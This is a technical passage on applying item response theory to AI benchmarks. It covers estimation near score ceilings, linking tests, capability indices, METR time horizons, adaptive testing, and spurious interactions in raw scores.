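Maximum likelihood gives no finite difficulty estimate for an item that every model passes, just as it gives no finite ability estimate for a model that passes every item. Suppose ten models of ability 0 all pass an item. Under the Rasch model, the probability of this result is 0.28 if the item's difficulty is −2, 0.83 if it is −4 and 0.98 if it is −6. Because the probability keeps rising as the difficulty falls, the responses show that the item is easy for these models but not how easy it is.

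An item's estimated discrimination can also become infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that this happens when every model above a certain ability passes the item and every model below it fails. Suppose five models have abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and only the two weakest fail an item of difficulty −0.5. The probability of this pattern is 0.24 if the discrimination is 1, 0.77 if it is 4 and 0.99 if it is 10. Because the probability keeps rising with discrimination, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step. But even if the true discrimination is 1, this pattern will occur about a quarter of the time.

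Analysts who select the items with the highest estimated discrimination will therefore tend to select items whose estimates are inflated by chance. To measure this effect, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their AI models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 per cent on HarmBench, averaged over ten splits. An item's information at its own difficulty is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so an item that keeps 28 per cent of its discrimination keeps only about 8 per cent of that information.

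The researchers then added priors that make very large discriminations and extremely easy or hard items unlikely. The top 25 items now kept 68 per cent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76 per cent on HarmBench, while most other estimates barely changed.

This improvement doesn't prove that the estimates became more accurate. A strong enough prior would give every item the same discrimination in both halves, so the items would keep 100 per cent of their discrimination even though the data had not affected the estimates.

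Trying the selected items on new models is a more convincing test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose items using three quarters of their models and tested them on the rest. For one trait, 25 selected items recovered the full score with a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random sets of 25. For another trait, the errors were 0.065 and 0.067. Choosing items by their estimated discriminations is therefore better than choosing them at random, but sometimes only slightly.

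### Above the hardest informative item

Priors make ability estimates finite, but they don't add evidence about the top of the scale. When a system's ability is well above the difficulty of the hardest informative item, its estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the item response curve.

Some item response models use a cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one. With suitable scaling, the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point, so telling them apart would take a great deal of data. A third option is a logistic curve with an upper asymptote of 0.995. The table shows the ability each curve implies for a system that takes items of difficulty 0.

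| Pass rate | Logistic | Cumulative normal | Logistic with d = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

The three curves' estimates agree for the weaker system but differ by up to 1.3 logits for the stronger one. More responses to the same easy items would make the pass rate more precise, but showing which curve is right would take a very large number of them.

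The difficulties of very hard items can be extrapolations too. In Paquin and Jain's fit, the hardest item has a difficulty of 7.12, but the best model has an ability of only 3.14. Guessing can produce such values. If every model guesses on a question with four options, about 25 per cent will answer correctly, regardless of ability. A two-parameter curve with a discrimination of 0.2 can fit this reasonably well, but puts the item's difficulty about 5.5 logits above the average model's ability.

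Extrapolating to harder items is also risky. A system that gets 99 of 100 easy items right has an ability between 2.9 and 8.3, according to the exact interval calculated earlier. Its pass rate on items of difficulty 5 could therefore be anywhere from 11 to 96 per cent. Even this range assumes that the harder items measure the same trait as the easy ones.

### Is ability the right thing to measure?

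A precise estimate can still measure something the reader doesn't care about. Jo and Wilson argue that item response theory is based on a particular theory of what capability is, under which two AI systems with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates.

Suppose a test has ten items of difficulty 0, five with a discrimination of 2 and five with a discrimination of 0.5. Two AI systems each pass eight items. One fails two items with low discrimination and gets an estimated ability of about 1.8. The other fails two items with high discrimination and gets an estimate of about 0.45. Someone who wants to know how many items a system passes could reasonably object that both passed eight out of ten.

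But averaging assumes a theory too. Jo and Wilson point out that it treats all questions as equally informative, which is also questionable if some are ambiguous or can be passed by guessing. They don't claim that either theory is always better, but they want evaluators to state and justify the one they use. They also discuss alternatives, such as models that list the skills each item requires. For instance, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction.

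The choice often makes little difference to rankings. Jo and Wilson compared the two approaches on seven open-source models and eight tasks and found generally consistent rankings. *A Psychometric Alternative to Static Benchmarks* reports that between 23 and 31 per cent of more than 3,000 models moved by over ten places when ability replaced accuracy, but ten places is only about a third of one per cent of the list.

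Averaging scores is clearly worse than fitting an item response model when systems take different items. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products, one of which faced only easy attacks. Averaging gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, while the two-parameter model recovered the order perfectly. In another simulation, where every system took every item, both methods got the order right. Kang generated all the data from the two-parameter model, which gives that model an unfair advantage, but the problem with comparing averages from easy and hard tests doesn't depend on how the data were generated.

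The choice between the Rasch and two-parameter models matters more near a ceiling. If the leading systems fail only two or three items each, the two-parameter model will rank them by the discriminations of those few items, which may be badly estimated. The Rasch model avoids this problem because it ranks systems only by how many items they failed. A ranking of the leaders that holds under both models is more trustworthy than one that depends on the estimated discriminations.

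### Checks to report

**Held-out prediction.** Analysts should fit the model with some systems left out, then test how well it predicts those systems' responses. Near a ceiling, the percentage of correct predictions is misleading. If the strongest systems pass 98 per cent of items, always predicting a pass will be right 98 per cent of the time. Analysts should therefore compare the model's predictions with a simple baseline, such as each item's pass rate, and report the comparison separately for the strongest systems.

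Analysts should test how sensitive the results are to the priors by repeating the analysis with wider and narrower ones. If the gap between two leading systems changes substantially, much of the apparent difference comes from the prior.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted item difficulties using 12 language models, then refitted them 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark, which the paper presents as evidence that 12 models are enough.

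Leaving out one model at a time is a weak test, because each refit shares 11 of its 12 models with the original. Even if all the items were equally difficult and every response were a coin toss, an item's number of passes among the 12 models would correlate at √(11/12), or 0.96, with its number among 11 of them. Leaving out a whole family at a time is a stronger test, because it removes all the models likely to share the same quirks. Analysts should report how much the difficulties change in logits and whether the remaining top models stay in the same order.

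**Tests of dimensionality.** Analysts should also compare fits with one, two and more traits on systems left out of the fitting. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for their eight safety benchmarks, adding a second trait improved the log-likelihood of the held-out responses by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by only 2,286. BIC favoured two traits, while AIC, calculated on the data used for fitting, kept improving up to four, the largest number they tried. The evidence for at least two traits is strong, but the exact number is less certain. If a benchmark measures more than one trait, analysts should report a separate ability for each, because systems that tie on the combined scale may differ considerably on the individual traits.

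## How can measurement be extended above a saturated test?

Testers can replace a saturated test with a harder one. To compare 60 per cent on the new test with 99 per cent on the old one, they need to know how much harder the new test is. They can find out by giving both tests to some of the same systems, or by judging difficulty from something other than the systems' results, such as how long the tasks take people.

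### Linking two tests

Linking places two tests on one scale using items or test-takers they share. School exams often use shared items, because a pupil who takes two exams may learn from the first. Most language models don't learn from taking a test, so the same models can take both.

Suppose every item on test A has difficulty 0, the items on test B are also equally difficult, and a group of similar models averages 88 per cent on A and 27 per cent on B. Under the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds of success is the gap between the models' ability and the items' difficulty:

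Test A: ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99

Test B: ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.99

The models are about 2 logits above A's items and 1 logit below B's, so B's items are about 3.0 logits harder.

A new model then gets 99 of 100 items right on A and 60 of 100 on B. Its score on A alone implies an ability of 4.6, and its score on B alone implies 3.0 + ln(0.6/0.4), or 3.4. The best estimate from both tests is about 3.5, the ability at which the expected total is 159. This is close to the estimate from B alone because B provides 89 per cent of the information at that ability (23.6 units, compared with 2.9 from A). The standard error is 0.19 with both tests and 0.59 with A alone.

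These figures treat the 3.0 logits as exact. If only one model with those scores had taken both 100-item tests, the difficulty of B relative to A would have a standard error of 0.38 logits. With ten such models, it would be 0.12. This error affects comparisons between the new model and older ones that took only A, but not comparisons between two models that both took B, because any mistake in B's position shifts both estimates equally.

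When items vary in difficulty and discrimination, analysts can fit one item response model to both tests. If that takes too much computation, they can fit the tests separately and then align the scales. Suppose the AI models that took both tests have a mean ability of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on one scale, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the other. Multiplying the first scale's abilities and difficulties by 1.25 and subtracting 0.25 makes the means and standard deviations match, and dividing its discriminations by 1.25 keeps every predicted probability the same. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of alignment to join separately fitted blocks of at least 100 items, since every AI model in the study had answered every item.

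### When a link fails

A link works best when the shared models score in the middle range on both tests. If the only shared model had an ability of −1, it would score about 27 on A and 2 on B. If it got 3 items right on B, the estimated gap between the tests would be 2.5 logits, and if it got 1 right, the gap would be 3.6. About one time in six, it would get none right and the estimate would be infinite. A model near the ceiling of A causes a similar problem, because the estimate then depends on the few items it gets wrong on A. The best single model for this link would have an ability of 1.5, with expected scores of 82 on A and 18 on B.

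Developers of a new benchmark can link it to the old one much more precisely if they include some models from a year or two earlier, rather than running it only on the newest models, which have saturated the old benchmark.

If no model takes both tests and the tests share no items, nothing links their scores. Suppose older models average 88 per cent on test A and newer ones average 27 per cent on test B. These scores are equally compatible with B being much harder and with the newer models being much worse.

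Linking also goes wrong if the tests measure different traits. Suppose A has science questions and B has programming tasks. General-purpose models score 88 on A and 27 on B, which makes B 3.0 logits harder, but models trained mainly for programming score 88 and 50, which makes it only 2.0 logits harder. A new model that scores 60 on B has an ability of 3.4 by the first link and 2.4 by the second. More data won't show which is right, because the two tests don't belong on a single scale. Analysts can check for this by calculating the link separately for each family of models. If the links differ by more than their margins of error can explain, it is better to report a separate ability for each test.

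The scores must also come from comparable procedures. Published scores for the language model LLaMA 65B on the benchmark MMLU include both 63.7 and 48.8 per cent, a difference of 0.6 logits, because the harnesses differed (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026, *Every Eval Ever*). If test A's scores came from one harness and test B's from the other, the link between the tests could be wrong by a similar amount.

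### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) applies linking to dozens of benchmarks at once and gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They model a benchmark score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope of the benchmark's curve. This resembles the two-parameter model, except that it treats an entire benchmark as one item with a graded result. The slope mainly reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks has a gentle slope, because its scores rise slowly over a wide range of capability.

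The published fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The researchers kept only models scored on at least four benchmarks, to ensure enough overlap. They set the zero of the scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older commonsense benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The public index uses the same approach with different units.

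The fit minimizes the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, so saturated benchmarks have almost no influence on a leading model's estimated capability. If two benchmarks have the same slope, one on which a model scores 50 per cent has about 640 times as much weight in the model's estimate as one on which it scores 99 per cent. This limits the effect of errors in the answer key, which matter most near 100 per cent, but it also makes the positions of the leading models depend on a few of the hardest benchmarks.

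Those benchmarks are also the hardest to place. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. This is the same problem as linking through a model that gets two items right out of 100. The first model to do well on such a benchmark may look more capable than it is, until further results correct the benchmark's position.

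The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. This works fairly well, since the predictions account for an average of 81 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. If the hardest benchmarks in the collection are mostly about programming, models from developers who specialize in programming will rise in the index faster than their general ability improves.

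Using benchmark averages also makes a benchmark's weight depend on how it is divided. If someone splits a benchmark into two equally difficult halves and enters them separately, its weight doubles although the data are the same. A fit to individual items would avoid this problem, but Ho and colleagues couldn't get item results for many benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues also describe such results as rare, and their shared repository of evaluation results has an optional format for item-level data.

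It is hard to tell from any linked scale whether AI progress is speeding up, because the answer depends on the spacing of models near the top. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also indicated an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. In the real data, they found that progress became 1.95 times as fast from about April 2024.

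More recently, METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's own version of the index in a report on the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Random error seems unlikely to explain the speed-up. However, a few misplaced benchmarks at the top of the scale could still distort the figure, and an ordinary confidence interval might not reflect that.

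### METR's time horizon

METR also has its own scale, which expresses difficulty in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results.

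The curve amounts to a Rasch-like model in which the logarithm of human time replaces the estimated difficulty:

P = σ(k(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here, t is the human time for the task, h is the system's horizon, and k is how quickly success falls with each doubling of the task's length. If a system has a horizon of 2 hours and k is 0.5, an 8-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the system's chance of completing it is σ(−1), or 27 per cent. The system would reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 18 minutes or shorter.

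This approach is especially useful above a saturated test because people determine where a new task falls on the scale, so testers can place the task before any AI system has passed it. An item response fit can't place such a task. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* explains that items which none of the calibration models solved effectively all get the same maximum difficulty, even if some are much harder than others.

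But even a scale with no upper limit needs tasks hard enough to test the most capable systems. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as "nearly saturated", although METR had recently expanded it. In May, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable; only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

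The interval covers 2.7 doublings, which is nearly eleven months of progress with horizons doubling about every four months. It extends a factor of 3.4 above the estimate and 1.9 below it, as one would expect near a ceiling. Running the five long tasks more often wouldn't narrow the interval much. METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third, so repeated runs of the same task are far from independent.

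METR could report the horizon for 99 per cent success, which would be much shorter. It doesn't, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could greatly affect the result. Raising the required success rate avoids the shortage of long tasks, but makes the errors discussed earlier, such as wrong answer keys, much more damaging.

### Is human time the right scale?

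Time horizons are calculated on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve between human time and difficulty for AI. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A system whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than the standard estimates did. There are too few long tasks for any curve to be reliable above 16 hours.

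The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, reanalyses METR's data to account for this uncertainty. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

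If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon will be wrong by that factor, and the ratio between two horizons won't change. An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and that the available data can't rule this out.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one of these tasks, AI models had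 to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The longer tasks extend the existing scale, although estimated times are a weaker anchor than measured ones. The open-ended tasks leave room for improvement, but they may measure a different trait. If a system is excellent at long programming tasks but poor at judging research ideas, averaging the two scores would hide the difference that people most want to know about.

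Another way past the 16-hour limit is to predict horizons from the capability index. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, and they give the formula

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes. An error of only 0.1 units in C changes the horizon by 45 per cent, and Ho and colleagues' ten leading models were all within about 0.2 units of each other. Above 16 hours, there are no reliable measurements to check the formula against.

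Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations greatly overestimate how long a research task AI can complete in practice. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI, and says OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is a good reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of performance at work, and METR itself says its tasks are much cleaner than most real jobs. But people tend to give better models harder work, so success rates in records of everyday use can stay flat while the models' ability rises.

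### Scales of task demands

Human time combines everything that makes a task slow for people, including difficult reasoning, specialized knowledge and length. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) separates these demands with 18 written rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one demand, and applies them to 63 tasks and 15 language models. The rubric's descriptions determine a task's level, whether or not any system can pass the task.

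Suppose a system passes 90 per cent of tasks at level 3 for reasoning, 50 per cent at level 4 and 10 per cent at level 5. Its reasoning ability is 4, the level at which it passes half the time. When a new benchmark appears, raters can place its tasks on the same scale on the first day. If the tasks are at levels 5 and 6, testers can predict that this system will do badly.

Such a scale doesn't depend on which systems have taken the test, and it can show why a benchmark is hard. But it assumes that the rubric captures what makes tasks difficult for AI, which may differ from what makes them difficult for people. A rubric that describes its top levels poorly would also create its own ceiling. If its highest category is "expert work or beyond", a routine legal opinion and an unsolved problem in mathematics could end up at the same level.

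Rubrics may be especially useful for measuring dispositions. Human working time is not an obvious measure of how hard it is to refuse a harmful request, but raters could grade requests by how well their purpose is disguised. Researchers would still need to check that systems refuse the higher-graded requests less often.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test starts with an item of medium difficulty and updates the estimate of ability after each response. It then picks the item that is most informative at the new estimate, and stops after a fixed number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

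*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* selects test items adaptively, using item properties fitted to 102 language models. It tests this method on six other models at many points during their training, and judges it partly by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that tests the same capability. With 10 items per benchmark, the average error was 20.0 ranks for accuracy on random items and 10.1 for the adaptive method. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3, so the adaptive method helped more on the shorter test.

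The method also seemed to postpone saturation. In the last 30 per cent of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stopped rising consistently, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept improving. Over the whole run, the rank correlation with the amount of training was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for the adaptive estimate. HellaSwag still had enough hard items for this fairly small model, but in a random sample they had little effect on the score because the model already passed most of the others.

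Adaptive selection also avoids most items with wrong answer keys, because these usually have low discrimination. On MMLU, a random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01.

ATLAS, the adaptive test by Li and colleagues, uses a much larger group of more than 3,000 AI models and a three-parameter statistical model that allows for guessing. It estimated ability from an average of only 41 of the 5,600 HellaSwag items, with a mean error of 0.157 relative to the estimate from all the items. The choice of items clearly matters, since 100 random items gave a mean error of 0.240.

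The errors were larger than expected from the method's own standard errors. In that version, the test normally stops when the standard error is 0.1 or less. If the errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, their average size would be about 0.08, half of what Li and colleagues found. A likely reason is that chance inflates high discrimination estimates, as described earlier.

Newer models are also harder to measure with item properties estimated from older ones. On ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, Li and colleagues fitted the items using models released before May 2024 and then tested later models. The mean error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of the models and 0.091 when they left out an entire model family.

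### Why selection can't create headroom

A test can only use the items in its pool, however well it selects them. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 Rasch items with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 2. The table shows the standard error of the ability estimate for two systems.

| Items used | System of ability 0 | System of ability 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 50 items in the pool | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| All 1,000 items in the pool | 0.08 | 0.33 |
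| 50 new items at the system's own level | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The pool already contains 50 items well matched to the weaker system, but 50 new items of difficulty 5 would be more useful for measuring the stronger one than the entire pool. An adaptive test of the stronger system would quickly move to the items of difficulty 2 and then have no harder items left to give.

Preparing the pool can even remove headroom. Li and colleagues discard items that more than 95 per cent of models pass, which has little effect on measuring the strongest models. But they also discard items whose correlation with the total score is below 0.1. Suppose only the best of 3,000 models passes an item. If total scores are roughly normally distributed, the item's correlation with them will be about 0.06, because one pass among 3,000 results can't produce a large correlation. The filter would delete this item, although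 it may be one of the few that could measure the next generation of models.

An item's only pass can be a lucky guess, so keeping every item with a single pass would be a mistake. It would be better to set these items aside and test newer models on them. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* recommends refitting the item properties regularly as results from stronger models arrive, since this can separate items that once shared the maximum difficulty.

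### Using answer probabilities

Some language models output a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. Those probabilities may contain information that right-or-wrong scoring discards. For example, two models could both score 100 per cent on an easy test, while one gives the correct options an average probability of 0.99 and the other 0.90.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* combines both kinds of result in a two-parameter model. If q is the probability given to the correct option and P is the model's predicted value, each item contributes

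q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

to the quantity that the fit maximizes. When q is 1 or 0, this is the usual log-likelihood for a right or wrong answer. When q is in between, it is a "fractional response". If all the items have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the two models in the example get abilities of 4.6 and 2.2, whereas right-or-wrong scoring gives neither a finite estimate.

Probabilities also help to estimate item properties. In simulations that began with right-or-wrong results from 100 models, adding probabilities from another 50 models reduced the errors slightly more than adding right-or-wrong results from another 100. Adding right-or-wrong results to a sample of probabilities initially made the estimates worse, because the method weights both equally, although right-or-wrong results are noisier.

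This assumes that a model's average probability for the correct option equals its chance of answering correctly. The example above violates that assumption. A model that always gives the correct option a probability of 0.90, and always chooses the most probable option, is right every time. Its estimated ability is 2.2 when calculated from its probabilities, but infinite when calculated from its answers.

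The paper's application to MMLU shows the same problem in real data. It combines 6,465 model entries that have only probabilities, 57 that have only right-or-wrong results and 22 that have both. For the 22 with both, right-or-wrong results tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. Converting the probabilities into right-or-wrong results, by taking each model's most likely option as its answer, removed most of the difference in average scores. The remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct them.

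The two kinds of result therefore probably do not measure the same trait. Knowledge of the answer raises the probability a model gives to the correct option, but so does greater confidence in general. If further training makes a model more confident without adding to its knowledge, its probabilities on easy questions will rise and so will its estimated ability. The probabilities may still be a useful early sign of change for a developer comparing successive versions of one model under a fixed procedure. They are less suitable for ranking models from different companies.

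The method also has limited use for the systems most likely to reach a ceiling. Many leading models reason at length before answering, so there is no direct probability for each option at the start, and some companies don't release probabilities. The combined method can include such models, but only through their right-or-wrong answers, so it adds no evidence about the ability of a model with a perfect score.

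### What each method assumes

| Method | How it places items or tests | Main assumption | Limit at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking two tests | Results of systems that took both | Both tests measure one trait | The harder test's own ceiling |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average scores on many benchmarks | One number describes each model | Few good scores on the hardest benchmarks |
| Time horizon | Human working time | Each doubling of time adds equal difficulty | Few very long tasks with reliable times |
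| Demand scales | Written rubrics | The rubrics capture what is hard for AI | Few tasks at the top levels |
| Adaptive testing | Results of earlier systems | Item properties stay the same for new systems | The hardest items in the pool |
| Answer probabilities | Probabilities and right-or-wrong results together | Average probability equals the chance of being right | No probabilities from many leading systems |

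Human time and rubrics are the only methods in the table that can estimate a task's difficulty before any system has passed it, so they are well suited to designing a harder test. Once some systems begin to pass the new tasks, researchers can check these estimates against the results, as Fithian did by comparing human time with difficulty for AI.

Testers should collect the results needed for linking before the old test is saturated, since the older systems may not be available later. When METR moved to its expanded suite, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026). The new estimates mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals, which is good evidence that the two suites agree over the range those 14 models cover.

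## Why do effects seem to shrink or differ near the ceiling?

Suppose a developer adds an instruction to the prompts of two models that raises each model's ability by one logit. The weak model goes from 0 to 1 and the strong model from 3 to 4. Both take a long test of easy Rasch items, all of difficulty 0.

| Measure | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in logits | 0 to 1 | 3 to 4 |
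| Pass rate | 50.0% to 73.1% | 95.3% to 98.2% |
| Gain in percentage points | 23.1 | 2.9 |
| Fall in the failure rate | 46% | 62% |
| Average number of items per failure | 2.0 to 3.7 | 21.1 to 55.6 |

The instruction has the same effect on both models in logits, but in percentage points the weak model gains about eight times as much as the strong one. A developer who saw only the scores would probably conclude that the instruction helps weak models and hardly helps strong ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size of one variable's effect depends on another variable. The interaction is in the opposite direction when the effect is measured as the share of failures eliminated, which is larger for the strong model.

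More data would only make the developer more confident. If each model answers 1,000 items without the instruction and another 1,000 with it, the two gains differ by 20.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3. This difference would be highly significant in any ordinary test for an interaction in percentage points.

### Removable and crossover interactions

The same effect occurs outside psychology. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver with 100 km to go. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the driver was going 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if the driver was going 60 km/h.

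*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978), the classic paper on this problem, describes a hypothetical memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. The recall rate falls further in the second condition, but the data can't show in which condition people forget faster. The paper gives four possible curves relating the quality of the stored information to the recall rate, and all four fit the same recall rates. With two of them, quality also falls further in the second condition. With the third, it falls equally in both, and with the fourth, it falls further in the first.

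Under all four curves, memory is better in the first condition and gets worse over time. These two simpler conclusions hold because they depend only on the order of the scores, which a curve that always rises does not change.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale. Suppose the instruction raises the weak model's score from 50 to 73.1 per cent but lowers the strong model's from 95.3 to 90. No rising curve can turn the strong model's fall into a rise, so the instruction must have affected the two models differently. Loftus calls this a crossover interaction because the direction of the instruction's effect depends on the model. If the instruction moves both models' scores in the same direction, and the same model scores higher with and without it, some change of scale can remove the interaction.

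Equal gains are just as ambiguous as unequal ones. If two models each gain 4 points, they may still have improved by different amounts.

*Buy three but get only two*, a later paper on such two-by-two comparisons, offers a quick check in its subtitle, which says that the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable. The paper explains that an ambiguous interaction may come from two effects that add up on the latent trait, combined with a curved relation between the trait and the score. In the one-logit example, the strong model leads by an average of 35.2 points and the instruction adds an average of 13.0. The comparable figure for the interaction, half the difference between the two gains, is 10.1 points. This is the smallest of the three effects, so the check correctly flags it.

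In the crossover example, the interaction is 14.2 points and the average effect of the instruction is 8.9. In logits, the instruction adds 1.0 for the weak model and subtracts 0.8 for the strong one. Because these effects have opposite signs, the interaction remains on any scale that keeps scores in the same order, but whether the instruction helps on average depends on the scale.

### What the shape of the curve can show

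Loftus also shows that we can conclude more if we know the general shape of the curve. If every item's difficulty is at or below the weaker model's ability, each further logit of ability adds fewer points than the last. The only ambiguous interaction is then the one a ceiling produces, where the higher scorer gains fewer points.

If the stronger model gains at least as many points as the weaker one, it must have improved more on the trait. Suppose one model goes from 80 to 84 per cent and another from 92 to 96. If all the items have difficulty 0, the first gained 0.27 logits and the second 0.74. Any other curve that flattens towards the top would also give the second model the larger gain on the trait. Near a ceiling, an evaluator can therefore sometimes show that an intervention helped the stronger model more without knowing exactly how scores relate to ability.

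Loftus treats equal scores as evidence of equal trait levels, provided that the curve always rises, and therefore assumes that no underlying probability is exactly 0 or 1. This reasoning doesn't apply to perfect scores. If the strong model scores 100 per cent both with and without the instruction, its equal scores can't show that the instruction had no effect.

Designs with three or more levels of each variable allow a further test, called double cancellation. The table gives one of Loftus's invented examples as percentages. We can think of p, q and r as three models and a, b and c as three training methods.

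| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| q | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| p | 10 | 35 | 55 |

The order is the same in every row and every column, so no effects cross over. But suppose that on some scale each result is the model's contribution plus the method's. Model r with method b beats model q with method c, so r + b > q + c. Model q with method a beats model p with method b, so q + a > p + b. Adding these inequalities and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c. In the table, however, model r with method a scores 50 and model p with method c scores 55, so no change of scale can make the effects additive.

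This test can find real interactions that a simple two-by-two comparison would miss, but it needs precise scores. If each result came from a separate sample of 100 items, the difference between 50 and 55 would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the apparent violation could easily be due to chance.

### False interactions from raw scores

Embretson (1996) applied item response theory to this problem in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs*. She specified the effects on the trait scale and derived what an analysis of total scores would show as the sample grows without limit, so the errors she found were not due to chance. Interactions that were zero on the trait scale were often nonzero in the total scores, and the difficulty of the test determined their direction and size.

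The table illustrates this with the two models given the new instruction. It lists their gains in percentage points on tests of three difficulties when each model again improves by exactly one logit.

| Difficulty of every item | Weak model's gain | Strong model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 23.1 |

A team using the easy test would conclude that the instruction mainly helps weak models, while a team using the hard test would conclude that it mainly helps strong ones. Both would be wrong, even though both could replicate their results. When two papers disagree about which models benefit from a technique, the reason may be that one used a harder benchmark.

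Embretson also found that total scores understate real interactions, with estimates "biased inward", towards zero. Suppose the instruction helps the strong model by two logits and the weak model by one. On the test of difficulty 2, the strong model gains 22.2 points and the weak model gains 15.0, so a gain that is twice as large in logits is only about 1.5 times as large in points.

Morse, Johanson and Griffeth (2012) later extended this work from right-or-wrong items to items with several ordered answers. In *Using the Graded Response Model to Control Spurious Interactions*, they found that raw scores produced too many false interactions under some conditions, and that converting the scores with an item response model reduced the problem.

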